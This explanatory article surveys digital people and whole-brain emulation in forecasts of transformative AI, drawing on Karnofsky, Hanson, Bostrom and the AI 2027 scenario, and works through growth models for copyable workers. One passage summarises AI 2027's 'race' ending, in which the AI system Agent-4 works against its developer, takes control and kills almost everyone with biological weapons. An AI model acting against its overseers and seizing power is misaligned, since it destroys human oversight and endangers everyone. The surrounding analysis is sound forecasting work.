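# Digital people and whole-brain emulation in forecasts of transformative AI

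## What are digital people, and how do they differ from other digital minds?

Digital people are persons who would exist as software on a computer instead of in a living body. The usual example is a whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a whole brain and not only its behaviour. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, puts that goal a few decades away. Digital people still appear regularly in forecasts of advanced AI because AI might speed up research enough to make emulation feasible, and because a population able to copy itself as easily as a file would transform the world.

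Suppose a laboratory scans an accountant's brain and runs the resulting model on a server, connected to a virtual body in a virtual office. The copy remembers the accountant's training and clients. When a client writes, the copy reads the message on a virtual screen, thinks about it and types an answer, which the server sends as an ordinary email. The copy can also talk to clients by video call, with a virtual face and voice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes an office of this kind in his *Digital People FAQ* (2021). He adds that it could be quite crude, since most remote work needs little beyond a usable virtual computer. The original accountant may meanwhile have gone back to her own desk, and she and the copy share only the memories formed before the scan.

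The example treats the brain as a network whose workings a computer can reproduce. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse (a "spike") when those signals are strong enough. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Learning and memory depend on plasticity, the change in those connections through experience. A connectome therefore shows the network only at one moment. It omits the rules by which the cells respond and change, as well as much of the network's chemical state. That state includes ion concentrations and the density of receptors, according to *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*.

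### Copies and descendants

The accountant is what many writers call a mind upload, but Karnofsky's term "digital people" is broader. In the *Digital People FAQ* he treats uploads as the easiest digital people to imagine, and thinks it reasonably likely that real ones would soon differ a good deal from today's humans. He characterizes digital people mainly by two properties. They have moral value and human rights, as other people do, and they deal with their surroundings at least as skillfully and ingeniously as people do today. Engineers who understood both properties well enough could design such a person without imitating anybody's brain. He also imagines two digital people who marry and have a child by blending their minds. The child is a digital descendant of humans, though no one scanned a brain to make it.

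The probability of digital people, in Karnofsky's sense, is at least as high as the probability of uploads, because every upload of a person is a digital person and there are other ways to create one. A neuroscientist who thinks brain scanning is hopeless has a strong reason to doubt forecasts of uploads but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of digital people.

An AI system with moral standing and human-level skill seems to have both of Karnofsky's properties, whether or not anyone would think of it as a descendant of humanity. A prediction of "digital people by 2060" might then come true because philosophers and courts had changed their minds about AI, even if brain emulation were no closer. Karnofsky stretches the term further in a footnote. He considers a world in which highly capable AIs have no experiences and the entities that do have experiences have few skills, and suggests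 thinking of "teams" of the two as digital people. The phrase then describes a kind of civilisation more than a kind of individual, and a probability attached to it is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies which version they mean.

### Digital minds

A digital mind is any computer system capable of subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Caviola and Saad used this definition in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 researchers, forecasters and philosophers. The definition includes emulated animals and AI systems that don't resemble humans, but excludes systems that lack the capacity for experience, however intelligent. *Digital Minds*, an introductory guide updated in May 2026, instead applies the term to artificial systems that could matter morally for their own sake, and treats experience as one of several possible reasons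 they might.

The categories of whole-brain emulations, digital people and digital minds therefore overlap but are not identical. The table relies on Karnofsky's assumption that an accurate copy of a person is a person.

| Case | Whole-brain emulation? | Digital person? | Digital mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the accountant's brain | Yes | Yes | If it has experiences |
| Emulated mouse brain | Yes | No | If it has experiences |
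| Child of two digital people | Not necessarily | Yes | If it has experiences |
| AI with experiences and no human likeness | No | Open to dispute | Yes |
| Language model that imitates one person's writing | No | No | Only if the model itself has experiences |

The last column depends on whether software can have experiences. Karnofsky argues that a detailed enough copy of a human would. In his main argument, electronic devices replace the neurons in his head one at a time. Each device takes in and sends out the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so he would behave exactly as before. If his experience began to dim and he noticed, he might remark on it, but that would be a change in behaviour, which the set-up rules out. So he would notice nothing. Finally, the devices are taken out of his head and fed the same inputs directly, and the result is a digital copy.

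The argument shows only that he wouldn't notice a loss. A sceptic can reply that experience might fade without its owner noticing, so the conclusion needs a further premise, that experience depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out. Karnofsky accepts that premise and expects wide agreement, citing a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers endorsed physicalism, the view that everything is physical. But a physicalist can still think the material matters. Functionalism about consciousness is closer to the premise he needs, and Caviola and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which about 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards it, making it the most popular option but well short of a consensus. Much of Karnofsky's forecast would still hold if he were wrong, because copies without experience would work just as productively and would insist, as their originals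 do, that they were conscious.

Caviola and Saad's own respondents were more confident. Their median probability that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences was 88%, against 70% for machine-learning systems, which include today's AI. But they thought the first digital mind was more likely to be a machine-learning system (a median of 50%) than a brain simulation (15%), with 20% on there never being one. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the change in ranking between the two questions. One respondent ran into the problem of breadth, realising partway through that they had answered an earlier question about digital minds in general with only machine learning in mind, and that the possibility of emulation should have raised their answer.

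### Three terms for advanced AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky proposed the idea in 2016. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the term, which is defined by the size of AI's effect, with terms defined by what a system can do. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places even AI surveillance that could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments far short of this threshold.

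AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several others, arguing in part that human cognition isn't general to begin with. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten abilities such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. They stress that this is a test of human-level cognition, not a prediction of AI's economic effects. A faithful emulation of a well-educated adult would pass it almost automatically, even if nobody had worked out how to design an intelligence.

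Karnofsky uses the term PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement," for an AI system, or several working together, that can do what the name describes. PASTA could be narrower than AGI, since a collection of systems might run all of research and development and still be useless at other human work. The definition doesn't require experience or moral standing, so PASTA need not be a digital mind, let alone a digital person. It is relevant here because, in Karnofsky's forecast, it makes digital people possible soon.

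### Emulation and simulation

Specialists follow Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) in distinguishing emulated brains from simulated ones, although the terms are interchangeable in ordinary speech. A simulation matches a system's outward results, and an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a system have a state x that changes from one moment to the next under some rule f, given an input I, and let a second rule g turn the state into an output O:

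x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the system if, starting from a closely matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as the system's rule f, once one translates between the two sets of states. This second condition rules out getting the right outputs through a cleverly chosen G, which a simulation may do.

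Requiring an emulation's outputs to match the original brain's exactly is too strict, because even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until the outputs are unrelated. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulated person might then make different choices from the original, as long as the original could have made them too.

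*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model picks up the author's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. But if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the author would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the author's brain. More diaries, emails and recordings would narrow the gap, and Maximilian Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, grants that language models imitate a person better as they get more data. He still classes them as simulations, because their internal architecture has so little in common with a brain's.

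"At some chosen level of detail" is a loose phrase, and a generous modeller could use it to call almost anything an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues respond with minimum conditions. On the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they require that a minimal brain emulation

- include approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
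- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit without internal geometry;
- operate at the timescale on which neurons spike.

The team's report sets the threshold for a whole brain at 90% of the neurons, while its website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. At the 90% threshold, a model of a human brain could omit more than eight billion neurons, and the person might lose a great deal, depending on which ones were missing.

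A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, and how closely it matches the living brain is a separate, quantitative question. The minimum also omits plasticity, so a model could meet every condition with its connections frozen. An accountant emulated to that standard might be unable to remember this morning's email by the afternoon. Schons's stricter standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation, adds the full growth and pruning of connections, non-neural cells, interacting systems of chemical signals, neurons modelled in several parts, and a virtual body. The office example needs something closer to his list than to the minimum.

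### A human brain or a particular person

A faithful human emulation need not reproduce a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as humans do, from an "individual" emulation, whose activity resembles that of one specific brain more than that of any other. An individual emulation keeps most of the original's memories and skills. As a test for animals, they suggest that someone who knew the original should be able to recognise its emulation.

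The difference matters to forecasts because many of the predicted effects depend on copying people who are already trained. A generic emulation could learn accountancy as a human can, but it might not already know any accountancy or remember any clients. It might still count as a digital person, though someone would have to educate it before it could work as an accountant.

Beyond individual emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom list three more ambitious goals, which they decline to analyse because they consider them poorly understood and hard to test. The first is for the emulation to fill a human social role, such as a job. In the limiting case, the original's friends can't tell whether she or the emulation is answering them. The second is for the emulation to have the same kind of experiences as the original. The third is for it to be the same person, so that someone about to be scanned could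 reasonably look forward to the copy's future as her own. An emulation might achieve the first goal and miss the other two. Schons regards the accuracy needed to preserve identity as entirely unknown. Karnofsky, asked whether a digital copy of him would be him, answers "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much". That is right for his purposes, since a copy that does an accountant's job changes the economy whether or not she is the same person, but the question matters more to someone deciding whether to be scanned.

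### Where the idea came from

Mind uploading appeared in fiction years before it entered forecasting. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an early and influential forecast, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would follow if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write human-level AI. He compared uploading to moving a program onto a new type of computer, which requires knowing the program's language but not how the program works. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which grew out of an Oxford workshop that Hanson attended, covers the scanning, modelling and computing that emulation would need and sets aside the social consequences. Hanson returned to those consequences in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" means an emulated human. A *Book Review* (2016) on the blog Slate Star Codex describes the typical first reaction to his ideas as "No way! Impossible!", followed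 by years of thinking about them. Karnofsky drew heavily on the book for his 2021 essays on whether this could be the most important century in history, though he found its predictions too specific. Hanson had originally imagined uploads arriving because AI proved too hard, whereas Karnofsky expects AI to come first and do the research that makes digital people possible.

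## Where do digital people fit among the futures transformative AI could bring?

Karnofsky's expectation that AI will arrive before digital people is part of a map of the future that he drew in 2021 and reused throughout his essays. The map runs from today's world through transformative AI, then divides into a world of digital people, a world of misaligned AI (advanced AI with objectives of its own that are incompatible with human existence) and something else. Any of these may lead to a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy. Other writers expect emulation to arrive before AI, or doubt that emulation will matter much.

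### Karnofsky's map, step by step

The arrival of transformative AI is the step Karnofsky dates. *The Most Important Century*, the collected essays from his blog Cold Takes, puts the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He has in mind PASTA, AI that would produce new technology, which would pay for more AI, which would produce more technology. He doesn't treat steady growth as the default, because the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to sustain the recent rate for another 10,000 years. He therefore expects stagnation, collapse or a further acceleration, and only acceleration leads quickly to the other futures discussed here.

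What follows transformative AI is much less definite. The roadmap to Karnofsky's *"Most important century" series* (2021) says that the main force in world events might be "digital people, misaligned AI, or something else". Digital people are partly an illustration. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky expects similar consequences from any technology that could duplicate human minds and give people extreme control over their experiences and surroundings, and he discusses digital people because they make those consequences easy to picture. The roadmap could therefore be broadly right even if nobody ever emulated a person.

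The three branches can overlap. A misaligned AI might create digital people for its own purposes, and digital people might live alongside obedient AI that did most of the work. Karnofsky leaves "something else" open, but it could be a world where AI follows human instructions and helps biological people, much richer than today, settle other planets.

The last step is expansion into space. The *Digital People FAQ* points out that digital people can live comfortably anywhere computers can run. AI has the same advantage. Karnofsky's timeline allows about 1.4 billion years to fill the Milky Way at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, which he considers a massive overestimate. He concedes that expansion would be harder if uploading turned out to be impossible. A misaligned AI that killed everyone could still spread through the galaxy. The claim that the resulting civilisation would be stable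 depends on lock-in, in which a society's values or rulers become fixed for a very long time. Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weak points of his argument.

He is also unsure whether any of this would be good. He says he is urging people to take the stakes seriously, but he isn't telling them to be excited about filling the galaxy.

### What the odds cover

Karnofsky gives two more probabilities, both conditional on something like PASTA arriving this century. They depend on a distinction he draws in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*.

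Karnofsky sees "at least a 50/50 chance" that this century will be the most important one for humanity, because humans as they are now would cease to be the main force in world events and this would be their best opportunity to influence what came next. He gives at least a 25% chance that it will be the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because whoever or whatever took over would fix its values in place for billions of years. He warns that the 25% figure is only a rough indication. Both estimates are conditional on PASTA being developed. If his two-thirds probability of transformative AI by 2100 also applies to PASTA, the unconditional figures are at least a third and at least a sixth.

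Neither of Karnofsky's figures is a probability of digital people, and neither sets a minimum or maximum for that probability. This could be humanity's most important century because digital people copied themselves and worked faster than biological humans could track, because AI expanded across the galaxy in pursuit of its own objectives, or because civilisation ended. Someone who thought digital people almost impossible and an AI takeover likely could consistently accept both figures.

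Karnofsky thinks the first digital people, and the virtual conditions in which they live, could have a lasting influence because their copies would multiply so fast. Every past century has also shaped the future, but he argues that those earlier effects were chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions taken close to the transition. He accepts that later beings may make the same claim about their own time. A digital person in 2080 might say that their decade was the most important, since a decade could feel as long to them as a century does to us.

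### Three orders of arrival

In some forecasts, emulation comes first and is itself the transformative technology. Hanson's world of ems is the most developed example. In a talk transcribed in Hopenglish's *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers*, he names three requirements: cheap and fast parallel computers, detailed scans of individual brains, and good models of how each type of brain cell turns input signals into output signals. These don't include a theory of how intelligence works, so ems could arrive even while AI research was stalled.

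Hanson's order also requires emulations to be better or cheaper than other AI once they exist. Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, finds the same premise in the short story *Lena*, where scanned brains operate vehicles, write reports and translate. Nobody would run a captive human mind to translate a document if ordinary software did it well for less. A world where emulations come first therefore requires other AI to arrive late and then to remain worse or more expensive long enough for emulations to transform the economy.

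The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Sandberg's co-author on the 2008 roadmap, discussed emulation in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one of several paths to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. The other paths are AI, biological enhancement of human brains, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. A faithful emulation would start out only as clever as the person scanned, but faster hardware would make it more capable. Bostrom suggests that an emulation running at ten thousand times normal speed could read a book in a few seconds. He thought emulation relied less on theoretical insight than AI does, and more on technological capability. Emulated researchers could also go on to develop AI, which would bring a second transition.

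Karnofsky and Geoffrey Irving, an AI alignment researcher, expect the reverse order. In a 2026 interview summarised by Tom Reed, Irving predicts that superintelligence, if aligned with human interests, could bring mind uploads within years or decades. The length of that gap affects how much digital people would matter. If the first person is uploaded after superintelligent AI has been running for twenty years, the AI, or whoever controls it, will probably have already decided who owns the computers and what the law permits. Karnofsky's point about the lasting influence of the first digital people is much stronger if they appear before such matters are settled.

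In a third possible future, AI comes first and emulation stays rare or never happens. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* supports this view by arguing that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, even in simplified ("distilled") form. If so, employers would have little reason to create them. People might still want to upload themselves to escape death, or upload a dying relative to avoid losing them, and a rich society could run many such people at a loss. If emulations can't compete, Hanson's world is very unlikely, but there could still be a large digital population supported by AI.

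These orders also make the wording of forecasts ambiguous. If ems transformed the economy, it's unclear whether a prediction of "transformative AI by 2060" would have come true, because an em is software but its abilities come from a human brain.

### Uploads in AI 2027 and AI 2040

Recent scenarios show how far attention has moved towards AI arriving before emulation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Emulation is almost absent from the plot, although Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a story, already knew the idea, having written a long review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* in 2016.

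The story splits when OpenBrain finds signs that its system Agent-4 is working against it. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Misaligned AI gradually takes control, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 the scans are in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants. According to a footnote, only a few people have arguably died, which assumes that someone will run the copies and that a copy of a person is that person. Nobody runs the copies in the story, and a stored scan does not think or work, so this future has no digital people.

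In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain builds safer systems, and humans remain in control when superintelligence arrives in April 2028. A footnote about the following year lists questions that society must decide collectively, including whether people may upload their brains and make as many copies of themselves as they like, and what rights digital minds should have. The main narrative follows biological people, who receive a basic income, consult AI advisers on their phones and begin to settle the solar system.

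The scenario may also contain a more definite date. Clark (2025), in *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, a post to an online discussion group, reports that the forecast sorts technologies into science fiction, emerging and existing, and that brain uploading becomes emerging in April 2028 and existing in October. That would put working uploads within six months of superintelligence in the slowdown ending. The date is uncertain because the AI forecast behind it has a wide spread. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

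In both endings of AI 2027, uploads come after the transformation and contribute nothing to it. AI produces the effects that Hanson and Karnofsky expected from people who can be copied, including the runaway productivity in Karnofsky's essays. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 researchers working at 60 times human speed, and its successor's copies live through the equivalent of a century in six months.

*AI 2040 Plan A*, which announces the same group's next scenario, presents a recommendation and says that it isn't a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main measures as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Because Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe what they think should happen, the plan's treatment of any technology is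 weak evidence of how likely that technology is.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, a reader proposes uploads, which the announcement doesn't mention, as an alternative to building superintelligence from scratch. Developers would upload some wise people, run them at high speed, and trust them to modify themselves into something able to prevent others from creating superintelligence. This would make Bostrom's emulation path a deliberate policy. Emulation would have to be ready in time, and a ten-year delay is short compared with the few decades that the Allen Institute suggests. But the plan, as one of its authors describes it, allows many years with AI at roughly human level, and some of that AI could work on neuroscience.

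### A chain of conditional steps

For digital people to become a large part of the future by the route that Karnofsky expects, several things have to happen. Transformative AI must arrive (A), and humans must keep a say in what happens afterwards (H). Human emulation must be feasible with AI's help (F), someone must build it (B), and emulated people must become numerous (N). The probability of the whole route is

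P(A) × P(H given A) × P(F given A and H) × P(B given A, H and F) × P(N given A, H, F and B)

The table multiplies this through for the period up to 2100. The numbers are illustrative and aren't anyone's forecast.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Humans keep a say | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Emulation is feasible | 0.7 | 0.38 |
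| Someone builds it | 0.7 | 0.26 |
| Emulated people become numerous | 0.3 | 0.08 |

The route as a whole has a probability of about 8%, even though every step except the last is more likely than not. Confidence that transformative AI will arrive is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect digital people. Raising the probability of the first step from 0.9 to 1 would add less than one percentage point to the overall probability, while raising that of the last step from 0.3 to 0.6 would double it.

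The condition on each step matters as much as the number. A neuroscientist might give human emulation a 20% chance by 2100 if research continues at its present pace and still accept 70% here, because the table assumes that transformative AI has already arrived. Multiplying her 20% by the other figures would leave out the help that AI is expected to give the research.

"Humans keep a say" is the vaguest step. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee that controls the AI gives up its power or keeps it indefinitely. Humans have a say in both cases, but in the second a handful of people could forbid uploading or reserve it for themselves, so the later probabilities would depend heavily on their preferences. "Numerous" also needs a threshold. A thousand emulated people would be a scientific sensation but might have no effect on world events, while a billion would exceed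 the population of most countries.

The calculation also leaves out other routes. Emulation might come first, as in Hanson's forecast, in which case the chain starts with the wrong event. Engineers might design digital people without scanning anyone. A misaligned AI might run the brains it had stored, producing a world of digital people after humans had lost all influence. A full estimate would add the probabilities of such routes to the 8%, without counting any future twice.

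Another problem with long chains is that people seldom give any single step a probability close to 1. A forecaster might give a 70% chance that someone will emulate a human brain after transformative AI arrives. If asked first whether it will be feasible and then whether anyone will do it, the same forecaster might answer 70% both times, which implies 49%. The event is the same in both cases, so a low product from a chain like this one partly reflects its number of steps.

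## How would people who can be copied change the economy?

A company can order more machines this month, but a new accountant takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Economists therefore treat the supply of skilled labour as growing slowly, whatever employers are willing to pay. If an employer could copy an accountant who already knew the work, the supply of accountants could grow as fast as factories could make computers. Karnofsky and Hanson both conclude that the economy would then grow many times faster than it ever has. They disagree about how much else anyone can predict about such a world.

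### Ideas, people and the Duplicator

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* starts with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* rather than with computers. Someone walks into it and two identical people walk out, with the same memories and skills. Each copy costs something to make, but the number of copies is unlimited. Karnofsky thinks much of today's economy consists of working around people whose time is scarce. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could run every experiment the original has no time for, and some could retrain as physicists.

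The larger effect is on population. Output depends on labour, capital (machines, energy sources and other non-labour inputs) and productivity, which rises when people have ideas. In Karnofsky's account, for most of history ideas produced more food, food allowed more children, and more people had more ideas. Economic models that include this loop predict that the growth rate will rise. The demographic transition ended this loop because parents in richer countries began to have fewer children. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The Duplicator would restore the loop by letting people use output to create more adults immediately.

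Karnofsky gives the example of an economy of 100 people who each produce one unit a year. Every ten units pay for one duplicate, and 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5%. If ideas stay proportional to population, output grows by about 16% in the first year and 45% in the eleventh, and more than triples in the sixteenth. When Karnofsky instead made the population grow at a fixed percentage, his spreadsheet simulated about a thousand years without the numbers becoming too large for it.

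Karnofsky mentions two weaknesses in the argument. A larger population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, and economists still dispute whether growth over the past 5,000 years followed the accelerating pattern. Extrapolating that pattern literally gives an infinitely large economy within about a century, so something has to interrupt it. Karnofsky expects shortages of atoms or energy to do so eventually, but thinks the economy could double "every year or month" before then.

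### Changing speed and making temporary copies

Digital people could do everything the Duplicator allows and also run at different speeds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects an em's hardware cost to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An em accountant running at 1,000 times human speed would therefore cost about as much as 1,000 em accountants running at human speed, and would do about as much work.

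Speed helps most when each step of a job depends on the one before. At 1,000 times human speed, a digital person could do ten years of thinking in less than four days, which a team of 1,000 people at normal speed could not match if the thinking had to happen in order. Physical processes such as concrete setting would not speed up, though, and Hanson thinks that speed by itself would add little to economic growth. Karnofsky is more hopeful about speed, partly because fast workers could coordinate better.

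Hanson calls a temporary copy a "spur". It starts work in the morning with everything its original knows and ends or retires when the task is finished. He expects spurs to do most em work. They would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the employer would lose whatever the worker might have learned from the job. Alexander's *Book Review* gives the example of a hospital that saves a copy of a surgeon after one good night's sleep. It starts that copy afresh whenever the surgeon on duty gets tired, so it never has to pay for another night's sleep.

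Retirement could be very cheap for an em. In another of Alexander's examples, running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year. An em with $10 in savings retires by slowing to a thousandth of that speed, which costs ten cents a year, and a 1% return on her savings covers that indefinitely. But she experiences only about one week every twenty years, so a war or a bankruptcy in the faster world outside could end her retirement before she noticed anything wrong.

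Most people today would probably refuse to be a spur, a copy that is ended when the workday is over. Hanson replies that ems would see the ending as something like forgetting an afternoon, and Alexander points out that only some of them need to see it that way, because employers would copy the willing ones.

### Copies as experiments

Karnofsky thinks copying would also transform social science, which he believes progresses slowly because clean comparisons are hard to make. To test whether meditation helps people, researchers can compare those who meditate with those who don't, but the two groups differ in many other ways. Randomly assigning volunteers instead takes a lot of people and often gives an ambiguous answer. A digital person could make a copy that meditated for several years at high speed, then compare it with a copy that hadn't. Both would have started with the same memories and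 temperament. People could also look for their own prejudices by having copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent races or sexes.

These experiments would be better controlled than today's, but comparing one pair of copies wouldn't show much. Two copies of a person would come to differ even if treated identically, so each arm of the trial would need several copies. Results from one accountant might not hold for anyone else, so a general claim about meditation would still require copies of many different people. A copy put on a harmful regime for three years would also live through the harm. Karnofsky warns that without firm rules on consent, the same technique would permit an enormous amount of abuse.

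An employer could train workers by having hundreds of copies of one person each try a different way of learning a skill, then copying the one who learned it best.

### A simple model

The basic economics fits in one line. Suppose the hardware for one digital worker costs K, the worker earns W a year above running costs, and the owners reinvest all of it. N workers then earn enough each year to buy hardware for NW/K more, so

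dN/dt = (W/K) × N, which gives N(t) = N(0) × e^((W/K)t)

The number of workers grows at a rate of W/K a year, so it doubles every 0.69 K/W years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

If W is $50,000 and the hardware costs $1 million, the workforce grows 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years, roughly the pace of the world economy today. A firm that starts with 1,000 digital accountants has about 1,650 after ten years. If the hardware costs $25,000 instead, the workforce grows 200% a year and doubles in about four months, and the same firm has 485 billion accountants after ten years.

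That last figure is absurd, chiefly because the model holds wages constant. There isn't $50,000 worth of accounting for each of 485 billion accountants to do. As their number rises, W falls and growth slows until a new worker barely repays the cost of its hardware. The model also leaves out hardware wear. If a fifth of the hardware fails each year, the growth rate becomes W/K − 0.2, and in the $1 million case the workforce shrinks.

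Land and energy also eventually become scarce, which raises running costs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could grow by at most 79% a year with today's fossil-fuel supply, and by at most 45% if everything ran on solar power and batteries.

Slow physical investment is easier to miss, because K looks like an ordinary price. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* starts with a calculation much like the one above, for a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. The robot pays for itself in five months. But its price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, since manufacturers spread that cost over many years. Doubling the number of robots in one year would mean building new factories and recovering their cost in that year instead of over ten. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections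 raise Forethought's estimate to between one and two years. It then falls back to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

Technical progress, by contrast, would speed up growth. Halving K doubles the growth rate, so a workforce that improves its own hardware would grow faster and faster until one of the other limits slowed it.

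### Hanson's growth model

Hanson had already dropped the assumption of a fixed wage in a paper from 2001. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^α × C^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and C is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour includes people and any machines that can replace them, whether emulations or other AI. While such machines are too expensive, nobody builds them, and human wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build these machines in large numbers, and wages then fall as fast as the price of computers.

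Let a be the yearly growth of general technology, h the growth of the human population and c the rate at which computer prices fall. The economy's steady growth rate g is then

before: g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5, γ at 0.02, a at 1% and h at 1.5%. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. Growth is 4.3% (0.0207/0.48) before the change and 45% (0.1036/0.23) after it. The numerator grows fivefold because labour now gets cheaper along with computers, and the denominator halves because investors can accumulate labour like any other capital.

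The table gives Hanson's variations on this result, with two more that follow from his formula.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Humans do all human jobs | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months |
| As above, but people still want some services from humans (5% share) | 27 months |
| Output responds 20% more strongly to each input | Under 6 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years (from the formula) | 34 months |
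| Computer prices stop falling (from the formula) | 16 years |

The last row is surprising because copyable workers alone leave long-run growth unchanged, and the whole tenfold increase comes from falling computer prices. This happens because Hanson, to keep the estimate conservative, assumed substantial diminishing returns even when labour and every kind of capital grow together. When he let technology improve with production experience, reducing the human share of the economy from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth no longer settled at a steady rate.

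In Hanson's model, wages halve every two years along with computer prices, while the number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year. Humans could still become much richer if they kept a constant fraction of the capital. The change could also come quickly. In a version of the model with many types of job, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

By 2015 Hanson had a different argument for rapid growth, one that doesn't depend on computer prices. His *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) describes each past era as limited by an input that people couldn't increase fast enough. Farmers ran short of good land. Industrial societies have plenty of land and can build machines quickly, but each extra machine is worth less when there are too few skilled people to run it. An em economy could manufacture the people too, so Hanson thinks output could double in a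 month or a week until land and raw materials ran short.

### What *The Age of Em* predicts

In his book, Hanson assumes that emulation is cheap and uses standard social science to predict what would follow. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and AI that is still less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so engineers can make only a limited set of "tweaks".

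His best-known prediction is that almost all wages will fall to within about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once about 1,000 people have been scanned and are competing for jobs. An em who held out for more would lose the job to a copy of someone else. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. An em earning this little would work long hours, perhaps twelve a day, but it could live in a beautiful virtual house and would never be hungry or ill.

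The wage gap between occupations would also mostly disappear. Hanson reasons that firms today hire fewer lawyers than they would like because lawyers are expensive (quoted on Econlib by his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan). If a brilliant lawyer cost no more to copy than a janitor, firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Employers would have no reason to copy any but the best workers. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. The typical em would be as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists or heads of state, and would be 50 or older in subjective years, near the peak of its productivity. Trillions of ems would live in a few hot, dense cities. Traffic would limit the growth of these cities less than it does today's, because ems could attend meetings without travelling.

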